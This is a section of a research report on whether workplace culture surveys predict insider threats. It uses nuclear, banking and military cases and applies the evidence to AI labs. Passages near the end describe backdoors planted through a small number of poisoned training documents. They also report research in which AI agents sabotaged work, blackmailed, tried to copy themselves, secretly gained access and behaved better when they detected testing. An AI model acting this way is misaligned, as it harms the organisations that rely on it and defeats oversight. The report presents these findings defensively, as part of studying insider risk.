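Insiders may cause harm through carelessness, under pressure or out of malice. A culture score has the best chance of predicting careless harm, because careless habits are common and colleagues share them, and the least chance of predicting theft or sabotage by one determined person. The evidence in this section is about security, and most of it comes from studies of past incidents rather than surveys done before the incidents happened.

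### Careless, pressured and malicious insiders

Organisations differ on who counts as an insider. ATARC's *Insider Risk Best Practices* (2025) follows US government guidance in dividing insiders into intentional and unintentional, and counts negligence and accidents as unintentional. *Reducing Insider Risk*, from Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI, now the National Protective Security Authority), defines an insider more narrowly, as someone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. That definition excludes people who break rules through ignorance or pressure of work, although the guidance also covers them. A buyer should therefore ask which kind of insider a survey is supposed to predict, since a survey that predicts how often cabinets are left unlocked may not predict theft.

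Carelessness can also make theft easier. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe a Russian nuclear institute where staff passed through two radiation monitors in the hallway to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays they switched off the more sensitive monitor because work in the next building triggered it. Any employee planning a theft would have known which day to choose. A survey could well have revealed this, since an official at the site readily explained the practice when Bunn asked.

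Pressure on insiders can come from work or from criminals. A survey can cover deadlines and slow access systems, but it can't predict a kidnapping. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves held the families of two Northern Bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. Opening the vault required two managers, a control designed to stop one dishonest manager from acting alone. Both managers could have answered a culture survey truthfully the week before and scored highly.

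Employers have more chance to help when pressure on staff builds slowly, as it can with debt or blackmail. The World Institute for Nuclear Security's guide *Nuclear Security Culture* (2016) reports that many organisations offer support to staff with money problems or addictions instead of punishing them. A survey could ask whether staff would expect help if they admitted to such a problem, though nobody seems to have tested whether the answers predict who comes forward.

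Malicious insiders are harder still to foresee, partly because many start out loyal. According to NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), employees who had no malicious intent when they joined carried out three-quarters of the acts in CPNI's Insider Data Collection Study. Many had worked for the organisation for some years before they acted. Someone who later steals from the organisation may therefore answer this year's survey honestly, because they have nothing to hide yet.

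Some insiders think they are improving security. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania to draw attention to its poor security and earn a reward. An employee with that motive might sincerely give the highest rating to every survey statement about how much security matters.

### Fewer grievances or more reports

Culture could reduce malicious harm by leaving fewer people aggrieved or tempted, or by making colleagues more likely to notice and report a problem. These effects need separate survey questions. Statements about fair treatment and how managers handle complaints are relevant to grievances, while statements about what happens after someone raises a concern are relevant to reporting. A close, contented team might score well on the questions about grievances even if its members would never report one another.

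Small differences in willingness to report could matter a lot. Suppose four people notice that a colleague is copying files without a good reason. If each has a 10% chance of reporting it and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 34%. If each has a 40% chance, it is 87%. In practice people may not decide independently, because each may assume that somebody else will report it.

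### The evidence on grievances

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has studied whether treating staff better could reduce insider threats. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) first examined three incidents in which disgruntled insiders deliberately caused harm. They used public sources to rate each insider's engagement with the job, connection to co-workers and sense of support from the employer. Sense of support was negative in all three cases. Engagement was negative in two, but the third insider seemed fairly engaged in the job while working against the employer.

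The researchers then ran a survey through an information-sharing group for insider-threat professionals. They received 25 responses, one per organisation, of which 23 had usable information about misbehaviour. Each respondent estimated how supported and fairly treated the organisation's employees felt, and how often cyber theft and sabotage occurred there. The researchers did not survey the workforce or count incidents from case files.

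Organisations rated higher for support and fairness had less reported misbehaviour. On five-point scales, each extra point for support was associated with 1.04 points less misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71), and each extra point for fairness with 0.35 points less (0.12 to 0.78). Both results are statistically significant, but common-method bias could explain much of them, because the same person rated each organisation's support, fairness and misbehaviour.

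Only 22% of the 23 respondents answered every question, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. Respondents joined through personal and professional contacts rather than random selection, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't be generalised to other organisations.

Their computer simulation provides no further evidence that better treatment works. In a simulated organisation of about 1,000 people, roughly six insider incidents occurred over 20 years. Making employees 50% slower to become dissatisfied and 50% quicker to recover halved that number. But they assumed that all incidents came from disgruntled employees, so having fewer of them was bound to reduce incidents. They also assumed that only one in 500 disgruntled employees starts an attack each year.

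Carnegie Mellon has since turned the idea into advice. The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *A New Best Practice* (2018) proposes that organisations adopt positive incentives, and *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018) argues that misbehaviour may recur if bad management continues. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends the approach as a complement to rules and monitoring. The advice is also sensible because fair treatment is worth having even if it prevents no thefts.

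Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 92% of cases followed a negative event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. This supports the link between grievances and sabotage, but not necessarily the use of a survey. These events happen to individuals, often between surveys, and the personnel department already knows about most of them. Bunn and Sagan point out that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to more serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material.

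### The evidence on noticing and reporting

In the same sabotage study, supervisors or co-workers had been worried about 97% of the insiders before the attack. Bunn and Sagan use this finding to argue that organisations often ignore warning signs that people have seen. The figure may not apply to spies, who have more reason to avoid notice than someone taking revenge on an employer.

The shooting at Fort Hood, a US Army base, shows that colleagues can notice a danger without anyone acting on it. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people there in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory, and his colleagues knew he would soon transfer to another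 base.

The clearest evidence of a failure to report suspicious behaviour at nuclear plants is the case of Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US plants, including Peach Bottom, before authorities in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. The nuclear regulator reported that he had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report such behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did. The case is not evidence of an attack on a plant.

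A report can also stop with the first person who receives it. NPSA's *Monitoring and assessment* describes cases in the CPNI study where one part of an organisation knew about troubling behaviour but did not tell the others. This delayed any response and allowed some insiders to carry on for longer. A survey that asks only whether staff would tell their manager would miss this failure. It should also ask people who have raised a concern whether anyone followed it up.

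### What past cases can't show

Of these, CPNI's study comes closest to directly linking insider acts and security culture. It drew on cases from the UK and overseas, and NPSA reports that the areas where the acts took place often had a poor security culture. Staff shared passwords, left containers unlocked and let colleagues use their logged-on computers, while managers either didn't know or failed to deal with it. The study also found weak supervision and unresolved problems at work.

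The published findings cover only places with known insider cases, so nobody can tell from them how much these failings raise the risk. If staff shared passwords in 60% of the places where an insider caused harm, and also in 60% of similar places where no insider did, password sharing would not help to predict harm. If the second figure were 20%, password sharing would be a useful warning sign. Hindsight may also have exaggerated the failings in the known cases.

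The same objection applies to the 97% figure. Many people worry their colleagues at some point, because of a divorce, a bad temper or a drinking problem, and almost none of them commit sabotage. NPSA itself thinks it extremely unlikely that any single indicator will reliably identify an insider, and says that even a cluster of warning signs may have an innocent explanation.

Known cases also leave out insiders whom nobody has caught. If an insider is easier to catch when colleagues are already suspicious, studies of past cases will exaggerate how often colleagues notice. Collecting cases over a longer period doesn't remove this problem. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), written for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), covers cases from 1985 to 2017. That long period provides more cases of a rare event, but it mixes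 offices that used paper files with offices that used modern networks.

An organisation could study lesser violations, such as access violations, by matching each team that had one with several similar teams that had none, then comparing the teams' survey scores from before the violation. The people who select the matching teams should not know the scores. There may never be enough cases of espionage or nuclear theft for such a study.

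### Confidence in loyal staff

Bunn and Sagan warn organisations that select their staff carefully not to assume that insider threats happen only elsewhere. Their main example is the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. After she ordered an operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials added security staff at her home to stop an attack from outside. Some also suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because removing people from one community would undermine her claim to be secular. Two of her guards, including a long-serving personal favourite, later killed her.

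The case shows the danger of treating trust as a substitute for protection. It doesn't show that religion was a good way to identify the killers, since removing guards by religion would also have removed loyal ones. It also doesn't test a culture survey, because there is no published score for her security team. In another of their cases, Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

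A high culture score could encourage the same mistake. If 49 of a team's 50 members are honest and careful, a good score describes the team accurately, but the remaining member may be able to copy everything the others protect. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, used the bureau's internal database to check whether he was under investigation. Someone like that could easily recognise the purpose of a security survey and choose suitable answers, or not reply.

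### Can a survey measure whether colleagues would speak up?

Defenders of culture surveys can argue that a survey doesn't need to identify the insider. If it accurately measures whether the other 49 people would report something odd, one false answer hardly matters. This is a better argument than hoping a malicious employee will confess, and it fits the sabotage study and the Mobley case, in which other people had noticed warning signs.

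Those findings support the importance of reporting, but they don't show that a survey can measure it. No published study seems to have asked teams how willing they are to report colleagues and then compared their answers with what they did. The World Institute for Nuclear Security's guide describes colleagues as best placed to notice unusual behaviour. It offers advice and a questionnaire, but doesn't test whether the answers predict reports.

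The safety evidence gives reasons to doubt that staff who answer favourably about speaking up would report a colleague. At the Norwegian rail administration and on the Deepwater Horizon, staff gave favourable answers about speaking up even though many feared punishment. Reporting a friend may be harder than reporting a faulty valve. The World Institute for Nuclear Security says that 46% of people who see wrongdoing and stay silent do so for fear of retaliation, but it took the figure from a business blogger, so the exact number deserves little weight.

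Questions about past events would probably work better than a statement such as "I would report suspicious behaviour". Staff could say whether anyone in their team has raised a concern about a colleague in the past year, whether they heard what happened next, and whether the person who spoke up suffered for it. Teams with no recent concerns would have little to describe, so they would need a separate category instead of a low score.

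A live test could then check the survey answers. With senior managers' approval, an employee could ask colleagues in several teams for a password or for a file the employee didn't need for work, and security staff could count how many people refused and how many reported the request. Bunn and Sagan warn that realistic tests of insider protection are difficult and can endanger the people who carry them out. A harmless request avoids most of that danger, but it would show only how people respond to a colleague who openly breaks a rule.

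### Why investigators should not use survey answers

Moore and colleagues explain that they did not ask employees about their own misconduct because people are unwilling to report it honestly, and some of it could lead to investigation and punishment. An organisation gives its staff the same reasons to lie if it uses survey answers as evidence, for example by finding out who gave the most hostile answers when it is worried about an insider.

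Suppose 12 people in a team of 40 say they sometimes share passwords. The company traces and disciplines them, and the following year only two say so. Password sharing may have fallen, or staff may have learned not to mention it, but the score improves either way. A spy on the team would have answered "never" in both years, so the investigation would have found only people who were honest about a common bad habit.

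Tracing people who criticise management could do more harm. Some of them are trying to get a problem fixed, and an investigation would give them a real grievance. Moore and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on monitoring and punishment can alienate staff and worsen insider threats. No published experiment seems to have measured how much less candid staff become after an employer uses survey answers against someone, but the effect would probably last, because staff would remember what happened at the time of the next survey.

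New monitoring software may make it more tempting to use individual survey answers to look for insiders. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) consider AI systems that look for suspicious patterns across several data sources at nuclear facilities. They note that data on insiders are scarce and that these systems could be misused or reduce privacy. Adding survey answers to such a system would be technically easy, so the safest arrangement is for an outside body to hold the individual answers and give the employer only team results.

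Investigators still need information about individuals, which they can get from access logs and a confidential reporting line. NPSA recommends such a line as well as periodic surveys of staff opinion. The survey invitation should direct anyone concerned about a particular person to the reporting line, because people who fill in a survey have usually agreed only to describe their workplace, while people who use the line know they are starting an inquiry. The invitation should also explain what will happen if somebody mentions an immediate danger in a comment box.

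## Applying the evidence at AI labs

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ people who could copy or tamper with technology that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. No lab appears to have published culture scores alongside security results. The cases and rules in this section are about security, but most of the reasons to expect a survey to work or fail at a lab come from safety research in other industries.

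### What an insider could take or damage

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that anyone who copies them can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

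The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice. At 100 megabits per second, two terabytes would take about 44 hours to transfer, although links inside a data centre are much faster. Most staff don't need to read the weights directly, so a lab can give them interfaces that resist copying.

If 20 of a lab's 2,000 employees can read the weights directly, a company-wide culture score mostly reflects the 99% who can't. A lab that wants to know how secure its weights are should assess those 20 separately, and they are few enough to interview.

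Model designs and training methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND points out that a model's architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorise, and that many more people need to know it. But the report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. Two of the 32 experts interviewed for it were specialists in insider threats, so its advice on insiders has a narrower base than its general advice on information security.

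An insider could also damage a model instead of stealing it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. An alarm designed to detect terabytes of data leaving the building would not detect so few documents being added to a training set.

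| Target | What an insider might do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy very large files | Transfer alarms and access logs |
| Designs and training methods | Copy small files or remember the details | File logs, but nothing if the insider relies on memory |
| Integrity of a model | Add harmful training data or alter the weights | Records of who changed what, and tests of the finished model |

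Survey questions about practice could help most with integrity, because colleagues may know that people change training data without anyone checking. But the damage may go undetected for a long time. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in which a company discovers a backdoor nine months after the consequences begin. An analyst who compared each survey with the next three months of known incidents would count the affected team's record as clean.

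Leaks can also start outside the company. According to RAND, a model among the best of its day has leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice. The two models came from Meta, which had been sharing its model with outside researchers, and the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed a customer's employee. A survey of either company's own staff would not have included the people involved.

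### Two cases of engineers copying files

The best-documented human case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

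Ding's seven trade secret convictions remain. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

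Ding took information about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* describes uploads to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Prosecutors said at trial that he had taken more than 500 confidential files.

The theft doesn't seem to have required much skill. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling as calling it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though at the sentencing the same judge called it systematic and brazen. Whichever description is fairer, an alarm for large uploads to personal accounts would have had about a year to detect the theft.

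The case also shows how an insider can falsify the record that a researcher might compare with a survey. While Ding was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he appeared to be at the office, according to prosecutors quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A count of badge violations would have shown nothing unusual. But the intern knew, and might have mentioned it in a survey with a question about whether people used each other's badges. A general statement to rate, such as "My colleagues take security seriously", would not have prompted the intern to mention it.

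The other case still rests largely on allegations. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that, according to the complaint, Li had access to components across all of xAI's technology and copied company data to personal storage three days before resigning. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges he admitted the theft in writing. That September his lawyer accepted that a judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but raised concerns about self-incrimination in a possible criminal case.

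xAI also sued OpenAI, which Li had planned to join. A judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 with permission to amend it, and dismissed it again on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets. Neither dismissal decided whether Li took them. heise online's *No plausible claim* quotes the judge's remark in the first ruling that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees".

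If the complaint is accurate, three days passed between the copying and the resignation. A quarterly survey could not have given a timely warning, but an alarm for bulk copying might have. Neither case shows whether these companies had a poor security culture, because nobody has published survey scores for the teams involved.

### Which insiders the security standards cover

A lab's claim to protect its models against insiders can leave out the employees best placed to steal the weights. In its May 2025 policy, for the security level it called ASL-3, Anthropic promised controls against insiders who had no access to the systems that process model weights. It openly excluded insiders who had such access or could request it. Labs revise these policies often, so a board should check the exclusions in the current version.

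The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition of insider threats. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign to state which attackers, including insiders, their protections are meant to withstand. The glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists senior managers, disgruntled employees, infiltrators, AI models and accidental leaks as possible insider threats.

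The Code describes a non-state outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, but it gives no such scale for insiders. One company could therefore plan for a curious researcher and another for the administrator of its model-weight storage, and both could say they had covered insider threats.

Companies that sign the Code should check the backgrounds of people who might gain access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering. They should also test whether the protections work, including through "periodic personnel integrity testing". The Code doesn't describe such a test, but a staged request for a restricted file seems to fit. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

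### What is known about culture at the labs

Most of the public evidence about culture at AI labs comes from interviews. The consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 people, including lab employees, government officials and outside experts, for a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department. Some employees were worried about lax safety and weak security. Their accounts are worth investigating, because staff have often known about problems that formal checks missed. But the interviewees were not a random sample of lab staff, so the report can't show how common these views were or which lab had the weakest security.

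The EU Code asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture, and one of its seven example indicators is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks". Under the Code, staff should also understand the company's safety framework and know how to raise concerns.

That example has little legal force. A company can comply with the EU's AI Act without following the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the European Commission explains that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A company that signs the Code must promote a healthy risk culture, but it doesn't have to run a survey. The Code sets no minimum score and doesn't require anyone to compare survey results with later failures. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules only since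 2 August 2026, so enforcement is too recent to have produced much evidence.

The example is also about risk culture in general. An employee may feel free to warn that a model could help somebody build a weapon, and still leave confidential training notes in a channel the whole company can read. A good survey result under the Code would therefore not show that a lab's staff handle secrets carefully.

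A company that signs must either carry out integrity testing or find another way to check that its insider protections work, whereas a survey is only one example of how it might show that its culture is healthy. Giving testing the firmer status is sensible, given the evidence that people's survey answers can differ greatly from their conduct.

Incident reports required by law will be of limited use for testing whether survey scores predict security. Companies that sign the EU Code must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. These reports may eventually help the office identify common causes. But serious breaches should be rare, and the reports won't cover the ordinary lapses that a researcher would need to compare many teams.

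California's 2025 law on frontier AI will produce even less. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but as enacted, the part of the definition that covers stolen weights applies only if the theft results in death or injury. Compulsory audits elsewhere would help researchers only if auditors recorded failures by team and in the same form at every lab.

### What carries over from nuclear plants and oil companies

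Deadline pressure probably works at an AI lab much as it did at the Texas City refinery. If the approved way to move a file takes until Monday, an engineer whose model is due for release on Friday has to miss the deadline or break a rule. Labs can use a survey to ask staff whether they have had to choose between a deadline and a security rule, and what their manager expected them to do.

Reluctance to report colleagues probably carries over to AI labs too, and may be stronger there. The industry is small and people move between the same few employers, so somebody who reports a colleague may later need that person's recommendation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes the judge's observation that xAI pointed in its complaint to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. No study seems to have measured this effect on reporting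 at AI labs.

Fast hiring makes a lab's scores harder to interpret than a nuclear plant's. Suppose a team of ten loses two people and hires twelve. Only eight of its twenty members answered last year's survey, so a rise in the average may reflect newcomers' optimism rather than a change in how the team works. New employees have also had less time to see what managers do when a rule slows work down. An analyst can separate the effect of hiring from a change in the team's practices by comparing the answers of people who took both surveys.

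A nuclear safety survey can reasonably treat free sharing of information as a strength, but in a lab with a culture of open research, the same survey item would give a high score to a team that tells the whole company about an unreleased training method. The lab needs to ask separately whether people share security concerns openly and whether they limit access to secrets, since a good team does both.

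There are also too few labs to compare with one another, as researchers did with US nuclear plants. With five labs, a correlation between company scores and security failures would have to be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Researchers therefore need to compare teams within labs. This also avoids mistaking a difference in company policy, such as a ban on personal cloud accounts, for an effect of culture.

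### AI agents with staff-like access

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as searching files or changing code. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations should treat AI agents as potential insiders when they have authorised access to sensitive resources. Their memorandum is about US government agencies, but the reasoning applies to any lab whose AI agents can read restricted files.

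Existing insider programmes mostly define an insider as a person. Pistillo and colleagues list ways AI models have behaved like harmful insiders in research settings, including sabotage, blackmail and attempts to copy themselves or secretly gain extra access. They cite 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR on sabotage, and mention occasional odd behaviour by models already in use. They caution that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test won't necessarily do so at work.

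Employers can't assess the risk from AI models in the same way as the risk from people, although the memorandum calls the two "functionally indistinguishable", which may be true of the damage. A culture survey measures what colleagues have learned from working together. An employer could give an AI agent the same questionnaire, but its answers wouldn't be based on experience of the workplace, and a different prompt might change them.

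Even an accurate survey can be irrelevant to most of the access at a lab that uses AI agents. Suppose a team of ten people uses 40 agents, and in one month the people open 200 restricted files and the agents open 9,800. The team's culture score then describes the people, who account for 2% of the openings. The score may also reflect how carefully they supervise their agents, but only if the survey includes questions about supervision.

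Access logs need to distinguish access by AI agents from access by employees. If an agent works under an employee's login, its mistakes will look like that employee's violations, and a careful team that relies heavily on agents may appear careless. A team could also improve its apparent record by giving its riskiest work to agents whose actions nobody counts. Giving each agent its own identity and a named owner would prevent both problems.

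Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents under adversarial conditions, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they can do. Agents are easier to test than people in one respect, because a lab can put the same agent in the same situation a thousand times. But copies of one model are less independent than separate employees. If they share a flaw, they may all fail for the same reason on the same day. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which the EU Code includes in its definition of deception.

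### A test that labs could run

A lab that wants to rely on culture scores could find out within about 15 months whether the scores predict ordinary security lapses. It would need to work with other labs to get enough teams, and to let an outside body, such as a university, hold the survey answers. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI developers and US security agencies would share threat information, and such a centre could also combine the labs' results.

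The test could run as follows:

1. Before the first survey, the labs agree on the questions, the outcomes and the analysis, and the outside body records their decisions.
2. For the first three months, testers and reviewers check each team's security without a survey. This gives every team a starting record.
3. At the start of each of the next four quarters, staff answer a short survey. The outside body calculates team scores and keeps individual answers from the employer.
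4. During the rest of the quarter, testers and reviewers who haven't seen the scores carry out the same number of checks on every team.
5. The outside body ranks the teams within each lab, compares the scores with the failures that followed and combines the results across labs.

Managers should not see their team's score until that quarter's checks are over. If they saw a poor score and immediately fixed the problem, the team would do well in the checks and the survey would seem wrong. The only exception is a comment that warns of immediate danger, which the outside body should pass on at once.

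The checks would be live tests and log reviews. In a live test, an employee working with the testers might ask a colleague for a login or for a file that the employee doesn't need. In a log review, a reviewer would randomly pick a recent occasion when someone opened a restricted file and establish whether that person had a valid reason. Adding the results of the two together makes sense because a general attitude is more closely related to a range of habits than to any single habit.

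The questions should be about things that people have seen or done recently:

| Survey question | Related check |
|---|---|
| In the past month, has anyone here used another person's badge or login? | A live test in which a colleague asks to borrow a login |
| Did your last request for access come through in time for you to do the work? | A review of file openings without valid approval |
| In the past month, did anyone change training data without a second person checking? | A review of changes to training data |
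| Do you know which agents can act under your account? | A search for agent activity without a named owner |

Suppose five labs each enter 60 teams of 12 people, for a total of 300 teams and 3,600 employees. Each team has ten live tests and 40 log reviews per quarter, or 60,000 checks in total over the four quarters with a survey. At five minutes each, the 48,000 log reviews would take 4,000 hours, or about two full-time reviewers for a year. The labs would also have to pay for the live tests and the starting quarter.

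Each quarter, the outside body flags the worst-scoring fifth of teams at each lab, which is 12 teams per lab and 60 in total. Over the year, those flagged teams account for 12,000 checks and the others for 48,000. If teams fail 10% of all checks, there are 6,000 failures to explain. Here are two possible results:

| | Flagged teams | Other teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result that supports the survey | 1,440 failures (12.0%) | 4,560 failures (9.5%) | 2.5 percentage points |
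| Result that counts against it | 1,220 failures (10.2%) | 4,780 failures (10.0%) | 0.2 percentage points |

The margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, assuming the teams' underlying failure rates have a standard deviation of five points. This margin allows for the survey flagging the same teams every quarter. The labs should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would be useful, for example two points.

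In the first result, the true difference is probably between 1.0 and 4.0 points. The survey has detected a difference, but it may be smaller than the labs wanted. The result corresponds to a correlation of roughly -0.26 between scores and failure rates, close to the average in the safety studies. If lab teams differ from one another no more than US nuclear sites did, scores from 12 people would be noisy enough to make a true correlation of -0.40 look like -0.26.

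In the second result, the true difference is probably no more than 1.7 points. That rules out the two points the labs had agreed on, so they should stop using the score to choose which teams to inspect. The scores may have been too noisy to show a real relation, as defenders of the survey could argue, but scores that noisy are still no use for choosing teams. Defenders would need to propose a better questionnaire and repeat the test with it.

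Even the first result isn't enough to justify the survey, because the labs already have each team's record from the previous quarter. If underlying failure rates stayed the same all year, the 60 teams with the worst previous records would account for about 1,840 failures, compared with 1,440 for the teams flagged using the survey. The outside body should therefore check whether lower-scoring teams still fail more often than higher-scoring teams with similar previous records, because the survey improves the forecast only if they do.

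At a fast-growing lab, surveys are most promising for teams that don't yet have a security record. A team formed six weeks ago has no data from the previous quarter, but its members can already say whether they share logins or wait too long for access. The outside body could analyse new teams separately if the labs specify this at the start, though there may be too few new teams for a firm answer in the first year.

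Other results should count against the survey. Higher-scoring teams might fail more checks, as some phishing research has found. Or scores might be related to the number of incidents staff report but not to failures in live tests and log reviews, which would suggest that the survey measures willingness to report. A relation found at only one of the five labs would be a poor basis for using the survey at the other four.

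Neither a single theft nor a year without one should change a lab's conclusion about whether survey scores predict security performance, because either is very little evidence about 300 teams. If an employee of a high-scoring team copies a model's weights, the lab still has reason to examine its controls.

Before anyone knows the overall result, the labs should give the outside body the right to publish it. Otherwise, a lab could put the first result in its next safety report but quietly drop the survey if it got the second.
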